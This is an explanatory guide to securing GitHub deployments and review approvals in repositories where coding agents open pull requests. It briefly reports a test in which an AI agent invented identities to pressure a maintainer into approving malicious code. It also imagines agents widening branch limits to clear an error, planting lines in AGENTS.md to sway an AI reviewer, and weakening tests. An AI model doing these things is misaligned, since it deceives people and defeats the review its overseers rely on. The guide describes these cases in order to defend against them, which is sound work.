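- **Repository secrets:** no copy of the hosting key.

The last item is easy to forget. If the old copy stays among the repository's secrets, any workflow in the repository can still use it, so the environment does not protect it. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in its security roadmap that secrets shared across a repository or organisation are hard to use safely.

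For the branch limit, Ines should choose "Selected branches and tags" and enter `main`. The alternative, "Protected branches only", relies on branch protection rules and lets every branch deploy if the repository has none. The shop uses rulesets instead, so naming the branch is safer.

yougikou (2026), in *I Asked an AI Agent to Fix GitHub Actions*, describes this kind of limit refusing a deployment. A workflow tried to publish a website from a pull request, and GitHub rejected it because the run belonged to `refs/pull/47/merge`, a temporary reference that GitHub creates for a pull request, and not to `main`. The remedy was to deploy on pushes to `main`, since merging a pull request counts as one. Someone in a hurry, or an agent told to make the error go away, could instead add the temporary references to the list of permitted branches. Deployments from unmerged pull requests would then go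 through.

If the team wants previews of unmerged work, it can create a second environment with a separate key that can publish previews but can't change the live site. A mistake by the agent could then damage only a preview.

### Keeping the two kinds of job apart

The test workflow is harmless only while its file stays as Ines wrote it. An agent that can edit the file can give the workflow's token write access or request any secret left at repository level. The shop's own agent can't do this because its app lacks the "Workflows" permission. Ines can stop Copilot from doing it with a push ruleset that blocks changes to `.github/workflows`. She should set this up before she turns off the approval requirement. She should also check that no organisation secret is available to the repository.

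Tests and deployments should not share a machine that the team runs itself. GitHub warns that jobs on such machines don't run in an isolated container, even if they use an environment, so a test could leave something behind that affects a later deployment. An agent's tests are safer on GitHub's own machines.

Saved files can also expose a deployment to unreviewed code from a test run. Workflows often keep downloaded libraries in a shared cache to save time, and a deployment may reuse files that a test run wrote there. In June 2026, GitHub made the cache read-only for runs started by events it considers untrusted. A cautious owner can have the deployment workflow build everything from scratch, which takes a few minutes longer.

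GitHub has built a similar separation into Agentic Workflows, its system for running coding agents inside workflows. The system became generally available in November 2026. The agent's job has read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own limited permissions make the changes. These protections don't cover write permissions an owner gives the agent directly or custom jobs the owner adds, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

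Ines can test the branch limit without risking the live site. On a branch other than `main`, she adds a job that names the `production` environment and only prints a line of text, then pushes it. GitHub should refuse to run the job. If the line appears in the log, the limit isn't working, and a job from an agent's branch could have used the hosting key.

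## Requiring a human approval, and what reviewers do with it

After an agent's change has passed its tests, a required approval is the last point at which the server can require a second account's agreement before the change reaches `main`. The server can check who approved the change and whether the code has changed since then, but not whether the reviewer read any of it.

### Approval settings on an agent's pull request

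GitHub's approval settings treat whoever opens a pull request as the person responsible for its code. The settings still work when an agent opens one, but they can let through more changes than the owner expects.

In the online shop, Ines requires one approval on `main`, and GitHub cancels it if the diff changes. Suppose Tom asks the shop's own agent to correct the shipping fee:

1. The agent opens a pull request under its own identity, and Tom approves it.
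2. The shipping-fee test fails, so the agent pushes another commit. This one also changes how the shop applies discounts.
3. GitHub cancels Tom's approval because the diff has changed.
4. Tom reads the new version, finds a rounding error, corrects it himself and pushes the correction to the agent's branch.
5. Tom approves the pull request again. GitHub counts the approval because the agent is still the author.

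Tom's correction can now go onto `main` with only his approval. If he had opened the pull request himself, GitHub would have blocked him from approving it.

A second setting closes this gap by requiring approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who pushed it. With it on, Ines would have to review Tom's correction. She should use both settings, because cancelling approvals makes reviewers look again after a change but doesn't affect who may approve it.

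Even with both on, Tom's code can get through on his own approval. If he pushes his correction and the agent then pushes another small commit, the agent was the last to push, so Tom's approval counts again. He might do this without meaning to bypass review, for example by asking the agent to tidy up after him.

Requiring two approvals would help with the agent's pull requests, since both Ines and Tom would have to read them. But when Tom opened a pull request, Ines would be the only other person who could approve it, so his work would stop unless the agent's account gave the second approval. A team needs at least one more person than the number of approvals it requires, and a few more to cover holidays.

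Ines can also require approval from code owners, the people or teams that a file in the repository lists as responsible for particular paths. A change to those paths then needs approval from one of them. She could name herself and Tom as owners of the workflow files, `AGENTS.md` and the code owners file itself. The owners should all be people, because if she named a team that included the agent's machine account, the agent's approval could satisfy the rule.

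In all of these settings, an approval counts only if it comes from an account with write access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent invented online identities to press a public project's maintainer to approve its malicious code. The maintainer refused. Endorsements from invented identities like these couldn't count as required approvals, because an outsider's new account has no write access, but they might still sway a reviewer who does have it.

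### When the person who asked for the change approves it

A more ordinary problem arises when the person who asked the agent for a change also approves it. They usually have write access and a good reason to want the change merged.

If a GitHub repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot cloud agent to create a pull request may approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number. Somebody else has to approve it.

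Without this rule, Tom could describe a change to Copilot, even dictating the exact lines, then approve the result and merge it. This would not break the ban on approving his own pull request, because Copilot would be the author. A repository meant to have two people look at every change would then accept changes that only one person had seen. A developer in a hurry would have a reason to send changes through the agent just to avoid waiting for a colleague.

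GitHub can apply the rule to Copilot because it has a record of who gave Copilot the task. When Tom types a request to the shop's own agent on another machine, GitHub receives only the agent's push and pull request. Nothing connects them to Tom, so his approval counts.

The table shows whose approval can satisfy a requirement for one human approval, depending on how Tom's request becomes a pull request. The last column shows what would happen if Tom were the only person in the repository.

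| How the pull request comes about | Author on GitHub | Human approval that counts | If Tom worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent opens it at Tom's request | Copilot | Ines's | None |
| The shop's agent opens it with its own app | The agent's app | Tom's or Ines's | Tom's |
| The shop's agent pushes a branch, and Tom opens the pull request | Tom | Ines's | None |
| An agent opens it with Tom's login | Tom | Ines's | None |

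The third row, in which the requester opens the pull request, gives the shop a version of GitHub's rule for its own agent. Opening the pull request takes Tom a few seconds and records who requested the change. The team has to remember to do it every time, though, unless Ines also withholds the "Pull requests" permission from the agent's app.

If the app keeps that permission, the last-push setting stops the agent from approving its own code in Tom's pull request only if the agent pushed last. If someone else pushed last, requiring approval from code owners still prevents this for the paths they own.

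GitHub's rule is less clear about comments that mention `@copilot`. It refers to asking Copilot to create a pull request, but since March 2026 Tom has also been able to ask Copilot to push changes to a pull request that Ines opened. GitHub doesn't explain whether Tom's approval would then count. If it does, Copilot's commits could reach `main` on the approval of the person who asked for them, though Ines would at least have a reason to read them, since the pull request is hers. The simplest precaution is to have someone other than the comment's author approve the pull request.

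### A developer with nobody to ask

Requiring an approval does not get a solo developer's code a second reader, because the requirement either blocks every merge or is met by the person who wanted the change.

*"Push, PR, merge." Two minutes later* (dsiacci, 2026) is a first-hand account of this, posted on 1 October by a developer who works on a repository with several agents and no other people. On 9 September, an agent had prepared new entries for an internal catalogue, and the developer wanted them in production. Some of the existing entries in production had been edited by hand.

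At 07:08, before anything was pushed, the developer asked what the import would overwrite. The agent found that a full import would replace the hand-edited entries with older versions and reset their review status without warning. Over the next ten minutes, the agent added an option that creates only missing entries, wrote sixteen tests and tried the import on a copy of production. An import button elsewhere in the tool called the same function without the new protection, so that needed fixing too.

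At 07:21 the developer told the agent to push, open a pull request and merge it. The repository's instruction file linked those words to a release routine, so the agent ran health checks, the tests and a style checker, and looked for a version number and a changelog to update. It then found it had no credentials to open a pull request. At 07:23 the developer stopped it and told it to push straight to `master`, the repository's main branch. The agent pushed three commits and wrote down the new rule for later sessions.

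The developer argues that a pull request is a conversation between two people, and that the only person involved here had already reviewed the change while the agent was making it. Opening a pull request afterwards would have meant "approving my own review".

This is a convincing argument against requiring an approval. Asking the important question depended on knowing that people had edited entries in production, and a colleague reading only the diff might not have known that. The answer also came while the code was still easy to change.

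It is weaker as an argument against pull requests. A review during the session covers the parts the developer thought to ask about, while a pull request shows every line about to be merged, including anything the agent added after the conversation moved on. A pull request also lets the server block the merge until the tests pass. The developer in Karakun's accident was also working alone, and would have caught the deletions by glancing at the diff.

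A developer working alone can therefore require a pull request and a passing test but set the number of approvals to zero, so that the server enforces everything that doesn't need a second person. To keep the final decision, the developer can stop the agent from merging by adding the separate "restrict updates" ruleset. A developer working alone with Copilot cloud agent has to set the number to zero or use a bypass right, because under GitHub's rule their own approval never counts.

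### How often people review agents' pull requests

In public projects, agents' pull requests often have no recorded review even when there are other people to ask. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review, by a person or an AI, on 61.4% of them. Only AI agents had reviewed about 23%, and people had taken some recorded part in the remaining 16%.

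*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites 61.4% as the share without a recorded human review, but that share was 84%.

In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found recorded human participation in 30.1% of 9,616 pull requests by agents and 30.8% of 5,574 by people. This comparison doesn't support reading either number above as neglect of agents' work in particular. Many of these projects leave little trace of human review, whoever wrote the code.

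In these counts, Duma and colleagues classed every pull request without comments as unreviewed, so they would have missed any approval given without a comment. They also did not limit the sample to merged pull requests, so some of the unreviewed ones may never have reached a main branch.

On agents' pull requests, 25.9% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. A reviewer who tells an agent to fix something has usually noticed a problem, but may not have read the rest of the change.

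Changes to infrastructure files deserve a closer look because a mistake there can break a deployment or give a workflow more access. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed both application code and infrastructure files, such as workflows, container settings or server configuration. They paired each one with a pull request of similar size by the same agent that changed only application code, and counted how many had merged with no comment or review from anyone but the author.

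| Merged pull requests in the matched samples | Application code only | Application and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, larger dataset (687 pairs) | 47.2% without outside review | 43.1% without outside review |
| Agents, smaller dataset (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, smaller dataset (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

In the larger dataset, infrastructure changes got slightly more attention than ordinary ones. In the smaller dataset they got less, but with only 80 pairs the difference could be due to chance. In both datasets, though, agents' infrastructure changes merged without outside review more than twice as often as people's. Half of the unreviewed changes merged within about half an hour.

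One possible explanation is that maintainers use agents on their own projects and merge the results themselves, as they would their own work. Soualhi and Suleiman tested this by limiting the comparison to 2,232 pull requests from authors with no formal link to the project. The gap remained, with 82.7% of people's pull requests getting an outside review and 63.6% of agents'. But an agent's app can have write permission without any formal membership, so maintainers may have been using some of these agents.

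These pull requests all date from early in the use of agents, and practice seems to have changed since. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full pull-request histories of a set of public repositories. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% by early 2026. The share for people's pull requests had stayed steady at roughly that level.

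How encouraging this is depends on what counts as a review. Agarwal and colleagues also found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable share for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. GitHub's rule for Copilot does not count that developer as independent. Agarwal and colleagues also cite work by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, so a higher review rate may not mean closer reading.

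### No review, or no rule that required one

It is tempting to read these percentages as a failure rate for required review. They can't be used that way, because most of the data doesn't show whether the repository required an approval at all. A merge without a recorded review can come about in several ways:

| What happened | What the pull request shows | Did anyone get past a required approval? |
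|---|---|---|
| The repository required no approval | No review | No |
| A reviewer approved without comment | An approval, which some studies don't count as a review | No |
| The developer checked the code in the agent's session, and no rule required more | No review | No |
| Someone with a bypass right merged it | No review | Yes, with the owner's permission |
| An administrator switched the rule off and back on | No review | Yes |

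No rule failed in the first three rows. A project owner who is worried about those cases can add a rule or ask reviewers to write more. In the last two rows, the rule exists, and the owner has to check who can bypass it.

A researcher can read the active rulesets of a public repository, but those rules may not have applied when a given merge was made. Someone inside the team can more easily establish which rules applied. Manji knew the settings at Bashi AI and could therefore trace merges without approval to the administrators' exemption. In a public dataset, the same merges would have looked like those of a project with no approval rule.

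Soualhi and Suleiman's data supports the claim that agents' changes have no outside review on record. They conclude more broadly that these changes "bypass" inspection, but the data isn't evidence that agents, or the people using them, get past required approvals.

### What Amazon added and what it denies

In early 2026, news outlets reported that Amazon had added review requirements after outages linked to AI tools. Amazon has confirmed one new requirement and denied others.

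The first outage, in December 2025, affected AWS Cost Explorer in one region. Customers of Amazon's cloud business use this tool to track their spending. The Financial Times attributed the outage to an AI agent. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. It also listed a new safeguard, "mandatory peer review for production access".

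That wording concerns access to live systems, isn't limited to AI, and doesn't mention approval of code changes. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer, or whether the review applies when an agent gets access. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* describes the measure as peer review for AI-generated changes to production, which goes beyond what Amazon announced. The newsletter also objects that Amazon was laying off the people who would have to do the reviews. That is a fair practical worry about any approval rule, since approval takes reviewers' time.

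The second dispute began about three weeks later and concerned Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four severe incidents in one week, including one in which shoppers could not check out for six hours. CNBC obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, announced "controlled friction" for deployments that affect the most critical parts of the shop. The Financial Times reported that an early version of a meeting document had listed changes made with generative AI as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting.

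Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

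Treadwell's note and Amazon's denial may be compatible, because extra checks on critical deployments could apply to every change, however the engineer made it. But the public statements don't establish that, so the only new review requirement Amazon has confirmed is the one for access to production.

If Amazon's explanations are accurate, a required approval on pull requests probably would not have prevented either incident. One happened because a role had too much access, and the other because an engineer acted on bad advice. To prevent either one, a second person would have had to review the action itself.

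### Careful with code, less careful with actions

People who read an agent's code closely don't necessarily look as closely at the actions it submits for approval. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions and discarded the rest, many because the respondent had finished too quickly.

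Of the 203 developers, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action "without close review", compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could be due to chance.

These approvals are responses to an agent's prompts, such as a request to run a command, not approvals of pull requests. A developer who approved "without close review" may still have read some of what the agent proposed. The developers estimated their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

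The result still matters to an owner deciding how much a required approval can do, because one of the seven types of action was changing workflow, deployment or production settings. Such a change can take effect before there is a pull request to review, and someone who later reviews the diff may never learn of it. Even a team that reviews code well therefore has good reason to limit the agent's permissions on the server.

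Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Owners shouldn't expect a warning to replace a server rule, though this result doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

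Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to let through four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to deployment settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

### What reviewers struggle with

The same survey's results may partly explain why an approval can mean so little. Of the developers, 55% found it difficult to review large changes or changes across many files, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. 69% agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the amount of code agents write.

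Reviewing an agent's code also seems to take more exchanges. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. The code may have needed more correction, or reviewers may find it easier to ask an agent for another attempt than to ask a colleague. Each round changes the diff. If the branch is set to cancel approvals when the diff changes, the reviewer has to approve again, and by the fourth or fifth time may look only at the latest commit.

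Ines and Tom can make review easier by asking the agent for smaller pull requests. If the shipping-fee correction and the discount change had arrived separately, Tom could have reviewed each with one question in mind. He could also wait to review until the agent has finished and the tests have passed, so that he only has to approve the final version.

### Fixes after the merge

Some faults still get through review, and later fixes give a rough idea of how many. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied pull requests by five coding agents, merged into popular repositories between December 2024 and July 2025, and looked for later pull requests that fixed them.

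A later pull request counted as a possible fix for an earlier one if it merged in the same repository within 30 days, had a label marking it as a fix and changed at least one of the same files. Meeting these criteria is weak evidence of a fix, because busy files change for many reasons. Two of the researchers examined a sample of pairs, and an AI model then judged whether the later change in each remaining pair repaired a problem the earlier one had introduced. A researcher rechecked a sample of the model's verdicts and found that 90% of the fixes it had identified were real.

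Of the 4,505 merged agent pull requests that could be followed for the full 30 days, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. In the period that also had data on people's pull requests, the verified rates were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's merge as for a person's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

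This is only indirect evidence about review, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues didn't report the rates separately for merges with and without a review. Their results can't show how many of the faults got past a reviewer. The count leaves out faults that nobody noticed within a month and any that a developer repaired with a direct push. On the other hand, agents make small repairs so easy that people may now fix things they would once have left alone. The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merges.

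A 4.5% rate is probably acceptable for text changes on a website. For the shop, it depends on what the faulty merges change, since one wrong shipping fee could affect every order until somebody notices. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, so a faulty version could easily have been live for several days.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared several signals visible at the time of the merge and found almost no overall difference between pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't. Within a single repository, though, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. A reviewer who has time to read only one of two agent pull requests closely in the same repository should therefore pick the one with twenty commits over the one with two.

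## Deciding whether an AI reviewer may approve

A required approval normally means that a person approved the change, regardless of how much of the code they read. Two products, GitHub's Copilot code review and Anthropic's Claude Approvals, now let a model give that approval if the owner allows it. Copilot code review is separate from the Copilot cloud agent, which writes code.

In the online shop, no other person can approve Ines's pull requests when Tom is on holiday. A Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds, so letting Copilot approve them could end the wait almost at once.

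### How Copilot's approval works

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment doesn't affect merging. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit a real approval, as Cornelißen reports in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* (2026). That approval counts "the same way a teammate's approval would".

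The feature is in public preview and off by default. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes three levels of control:

- **Enterprise:** administrators can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organisation decide.
- **Organisation:** administrators can turn approvals on or off for all repositories, turn them on for some, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators.
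- **Repository:** administrators can turn approvals on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval. Copilot reviews the new version only if somebody requests it or the owner has turned on automatic reviews of new pushes.

Copilot doesn't review every file. It skips log files, SVG images and files that list a project's outside libraries, such as `package.json`. If an agent's pull request corrected a spelling mistake and added a new library, Copilot would not review the line that adds the library. GitHub doesn't explain in its guides whether Copilot can still approve such a pull request, so an owner should keep those files off the list of permitted paths.

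Copilot also takes its review instructions from the branch under review, not from `main`. GitHub presents this as a way to test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a coding agent change the instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is about to review. An agent could add a line to `AGENTS.md` saying that the shop's odd rounding of fees is intentional, and Copilot would read that line before reviewing the code.

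GitHub advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, so an owner who lets Copilot give the only required approval goes against that advice.

### When Copilot also wrote the change

GitHub does not say whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot wrote. Its announcement of the feature, its two guides to Copilot code review and its advice on reviewing Copilot's output do not address it.

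The evidence is indirect and mixed. An author can't approve their own pull request, and GitHub requires "another reviewer", which could mean another person, when the requester's approval doesn't count. But Copilot code review acts under its own name, `copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]`, so the ban on self-approval may not cover it. GitHub has also extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by Copilot cloud agent, without mentioning approvals.

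If the approval does count, Tom could get round GitHub's rule about requesters by having Copilot approve the change he asked it to make.

Ines can find out by turning approvals on in a test repository and asking Copilot to review one of its own pull requests. The answer could change while the feature is in preview, so she also needs a rule that works either way. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that requires a set number of approvals from a named team for changes to chosen paths. If that team contains only Ines and Tom, Copilot's approval can't replace theirs.

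### Reading a Claude Approvals policy

Anthropic has changed its position on AI approvals. When it launched its Code Review tool, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* called approving a pull request "still a human call". According to KBY Technologies' *Claude Ship*, Anthropic released Claude Approvals in beta on 24 November 2026.

Claude Approvals is one of three agents in a set called Claude Ship. The other two are Code Review, which looks for bugs, and PR Steward, which works on failing tests, merge conflicts and review comments. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* says PR Steward is designed to leave approving and merging to the team, and tells owners to use branch protection to require the approvals they want.

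A developer can try some of this with the `/ship` command before an administrator turns anything on. As Osmani explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026), the command opens the pull request in the developer's name, so GitHub would treat the developer as the author. The command won't commit changes to files that set rules, including everything in the `.claude/` folder, which holds the approval policy.

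For each pull request, Claude Approvals reads the policy in `.claude/approvals.yml` on the default branch, so the pull request can't loosen the policy that applies to it. It then applies the strictest matching rule, counts the approvals and posts the result as a check.

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* gives an example policy with a single rule:

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `version: 1` | Identifies the version of the file format |
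| `mode: observe` | Shows what the policy would decide, without enforcing it |
| `purpose` | Records the reason for the rule in plain words |
| `paths: ["**"]` | Applies the rule to every file |
| `claude: comments` | Lets Claude comment but not approve |
| `seats: 2` | Asks for two people, one of whom can be the author |
| `advisory: [claude/code_review]` | Keeps the automatic Code Reviews running |

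Whoever opens a pull request can fill a seat, but doesn't count toward GitHub's required number of approvals. If Tom opens a pull request, he can fill one seat and Ines the other. If the agent's app opens it, presumably both of them have to approve, because only a person can fill a seat. That would suit a two-person team. GitHub's setting can't do this, because requiring two approvals would block Tom's pull requests.

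A rule can also have a condition based on facts such as the number of changed lines, the account that opened the pull request or the branch it targets. The condition can also use a classifier, which is a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. Conditions can't use test results, so the shipping-fee test must remain a separate required check on GitHub.

This example doesn't let Claude approve anything, and once enforced it would only add human review. An owner has to write a different rule to let Claude approve.

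### How a change can merge without another reader

Anthropic warns that a pull request can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it, and gives four examples:

1. **The check isn't required.** Claude Approvals blocks a merge only if the owner has made it a required check on GitHub. In observe mode it normally doesn't block anything.
2. **The policy doesn't ask for anyone else.** With `seats: 1`, the author can fill the only seat. With `seats: 0`, a bot's pull request can merge without any person having looked.
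3. **GitHub counts Claude's approval.** If a branch rule requires one approval, Claude's can be the one.
4. **Claude approves without a review.** A rule containing `claude: approves` doesn't start a Code Review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. The owner has to make a passed review a condition.

These cases can combine. Suppose Ines enforces a rule with `seats: 0` and `claude: approves` for the website's text, and keeps GitHub's requirement of one approval. The shop's agent opens a pull request that changes a delivery promise from five days to two. Claude's approval meets GitHub's requirement and there are no seats to fill, so the pull request looks ready to merge even though neither a person nor Code Review has read it. Ines or Tom still has to press the merge button, because the agent's account can't, but either can do so without reading the change.

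If the organisation has set up Claude Approvals, anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch can turn it on. The same file sets how much human review a change needs, so changes to anything in `.claude/` should require a human code owner's approval. An Owner of the company's Claude organisation can turn the feature off everywhere.

### The case for fewer human approvals

At some companies, people can no longer read every code change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that about 2,500 changes a day went into Anthropic's main shared repository in May 2026, and more than 30,000 a day in September. At five minutes per change, reading 30,000 a day would take more than 300 people working eight hours a day.

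The team that makes Claude Code works in a separate repository and wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the first agent's conversation. On each pull request, several agents look for bugs and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate pass looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

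A classifier then decides whether the change needs zero, one or two human reviewers. Changes to some paths always need a human reviewer. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off a faulty feature.

Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests in this repository more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by a fifth.

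Wang also says incidents limit the whole approach, since saving reviewers' time is no use if people then spend it on repairs. The headline figures cover merges and reverts but not incidents. Anthropic is reporting on its own process and sells the tools involved. Better models or smaller pull requests could have lowered the share of reverts even if the new review process had no effect.

The argument rests on more than those figures. A human approval can also be a weak safeguard, and an approval that an AI gives under its own name is more honest than one that an agent submits through a person's account, as happened at Bashi AI.

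### When the same model writes and reviews

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code and also reviews the code. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer objects that several votes from one model are not independent.

Suppose that each of five reviewers misses a certain kind of bug one time in five. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same bug only about once in 3,000 times. If they all miss it for the same reason, they miss it together one time in five, so five reviewers catch no more of these bugs than one would.

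In paddo's process, a model from another company reviews a change after Claude has reviewed it. Logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026 contain 51 such reviews. The second model found at least one real bug in 45 of them and a serious one in 29. One of the serious bugs counted a customer's refund twice after a payment service timed out. Grok and OpenAI's Codex found it separately.

The result does not show that Claude misses a serious bug in 57% of changes. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some commits arrived between the two reviews, so Claude could not have caught the bugs in them. Claude also judged which findings were real. paddo calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark" and admits most of these limitations.

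The log also lacks a comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. In another of paddo's experiments, a Claude model failed the same two tests in all four attempts at a coding task, while a Gemini model passed them every time. This is evidence of a repeated blind spot in writing code, though not necessarily in reviewing it.

Defenders of Anthropic's process can reply that it relies on more than votes. Whether a build fails doesn't depend on a model's opinion, and a gradual release can expose a fault that every reviewer missed. Tests help less if Claude wrote them, because it may have overlooked the same case in both the tests and the code.

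The process also has two safeguards that paddo's lacks. The team turns every past incident into a test for the reviewing system and rejects any change to the reviewer that doesn't improve its score. It also stops the reviewer after three rounds; one pull request had previously gone through more than 50 rounds in a night. The incident tests can reveal a shared blind spot, but only after it has caused damage that somebody noticed.

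GitHub has partly addressed the same objection. Copilot's standard reviews now use three reviewer models and a fourth that combines their findings, according to GitHub's update notice *Copilot code review* (6 November 2026). Users can't choose the models, and the notice doesn't name them or their makers, so Ines can't tell whether any of the three reviewers differs from the model that wrote the code.

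A second company's model is worth adding as a commenter, because it is cheap and even a rough signal of missed refund bugs deserves attention. About a quarter of the second models' findings in paddo's log were wrong, so somebody has to check them. An AI can comment without its approval counting toward the required reviews.

### Who answers for an AI's approval

Blind spots are a problem that better reviewers could reduce. Responsibility is harder, because a more accurate model still can't answer for a decision.

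After a bad release, people want to know what evidence was available and who decided to let the change in. *AI 可以核准 PR 了，先別急著把它算進 Required Approval* (ryanvale, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese developers' forum, separates the reviewer's opinion, the merge gate and responsibility for the risk. Copilot's approval can supply an opinion and satisfy the merge gate, but a person still has to accept responsibility for the risk.

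The post's example is a team of two engineers, much like Ines and Tom, who require one approval and take it to mean that the other person has looked at the change. Once an AI's approval counts, a pull request can show the same green tick without the other engineer having looked, even though the branch rule is working as configured.

Cornelißen thinks the feature is better built than the headlines suggest, but advises teams to talk to someone outside development before turning it on. This is sensible if, for example, the company has promised a customer or an auditor that two people check every change, because Copilot's approval would meet GitHub's review requirement but probably wouldn't fulfill that promise.

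The Claude Code team assigns responsibility by the maxim "You land it, you own it". The author and the on-call engineer monitor a change after it goes out. This makes somebody responsible, arguably more clearly than a colleague's hurried approval would. However, the owner may have read no more of the code than anyone else. A developer who gave the whole job to an agent could be responsible for a change they first look at when it fails.

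According to paddo, even Anthropic never counts an agent's approval as a person's, and it keeps people involved in changes to billing, automatic updates and test workflows. In most of paddo's own repositories, paddo is the only person involved. Both sides rely mainly on machines, so they disagree less about human review than their arguments suggest. Paddo's main complaint is that the machines are all the same model.

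For the shop, the case against counting an AI's approval is stronger than the case for it. Reviewing even ten pull requests a day, at ten minutes each, would take Ines and Tom less than two hours between them. The shop also lacks the later checks that limit the harm from a missed fault at Anthropic, because its merges go live at once, with no internal release to catch a wrong fee. A trial of AI approval is reasonable, though, for routine work that is easy to undo, such as corrections to help pages.

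### Running a trial

**Ines observes the AI reviewer for at least four weeks.** With Copilot, she leaves approvals off and uses the assessments already in every review. With Claude Approvals, she keeps `mode: observe`. She and Tom write down their own verdicts on each pull request before looking at the AI's, since a green assessment could influence them, and then compare the two.

ryanvale warns against reducing this to a single accuracy figure, because ten correct verdicts on documentation don't make up for one wrong verdict on permissions. The useful result is a list of the kinds of change that the AI gets wrong. A short clean record also proves little. If the AI makes no bad approvals in 30 pull requests, its true rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 100, the limit is about 3%.

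**Choose the paths it may approve, and leave out everything else.** For the shop, this could be the help pages alone. The list should not include:

- prices, payments, discounts and customer data;
- workflow files, deployment scripts and the code owners file;
- `AGENTS.md`, `.claude/` and any other instructions that agents or reviewers follow;
- library lists and other files that Copilot doesn't review;
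- tests, which an agent could weaken.

Ines should also try a pull request that changes one permitted file and one forbidden file. GitHub's guides don't explain how Copilot's approval counts in that case.

Every path outside the trial should still need one human approval. GitHub's required reviewer rule can enforce this by requiring an approval from the team that contains only Ines and Tom. In Claude Approvals, Ines should use the rule Anthropic describes that requires a person who isn't an author, because the author can fill the seat under `seats: 1`. She also has to make the check required and move the policy out of observe mode, or the policy won't block anything.

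In the trial, the person who merges can be the human reviewer, provided they read the diff and agree to take responsibility for the change. If neither Ines nor Tom is willing to do that, the AI's approval should not count in the trial either.

**Set the measures and the end date in advance.** Three months would be a reasonable period for a small repository. GitHub's notice of 17 November, *Copilot code review* (2026), announced a view of how people deal with Copilot's comments in each repository. It can show whether the comments are useful, but not whether the approvals were right. The team has to track that itself:

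| Measure | Result that counts against the AI's approvals |
|---|---|
| Merges that somebody reverted or fixed within 30 days | A higher share than for human-approved merges to the same paths |
| Five AI-approved merges that Ines or Tom rereads in full each week | A serious fault in any of them |
| Faults that reached customers | Any that an AI had approved |
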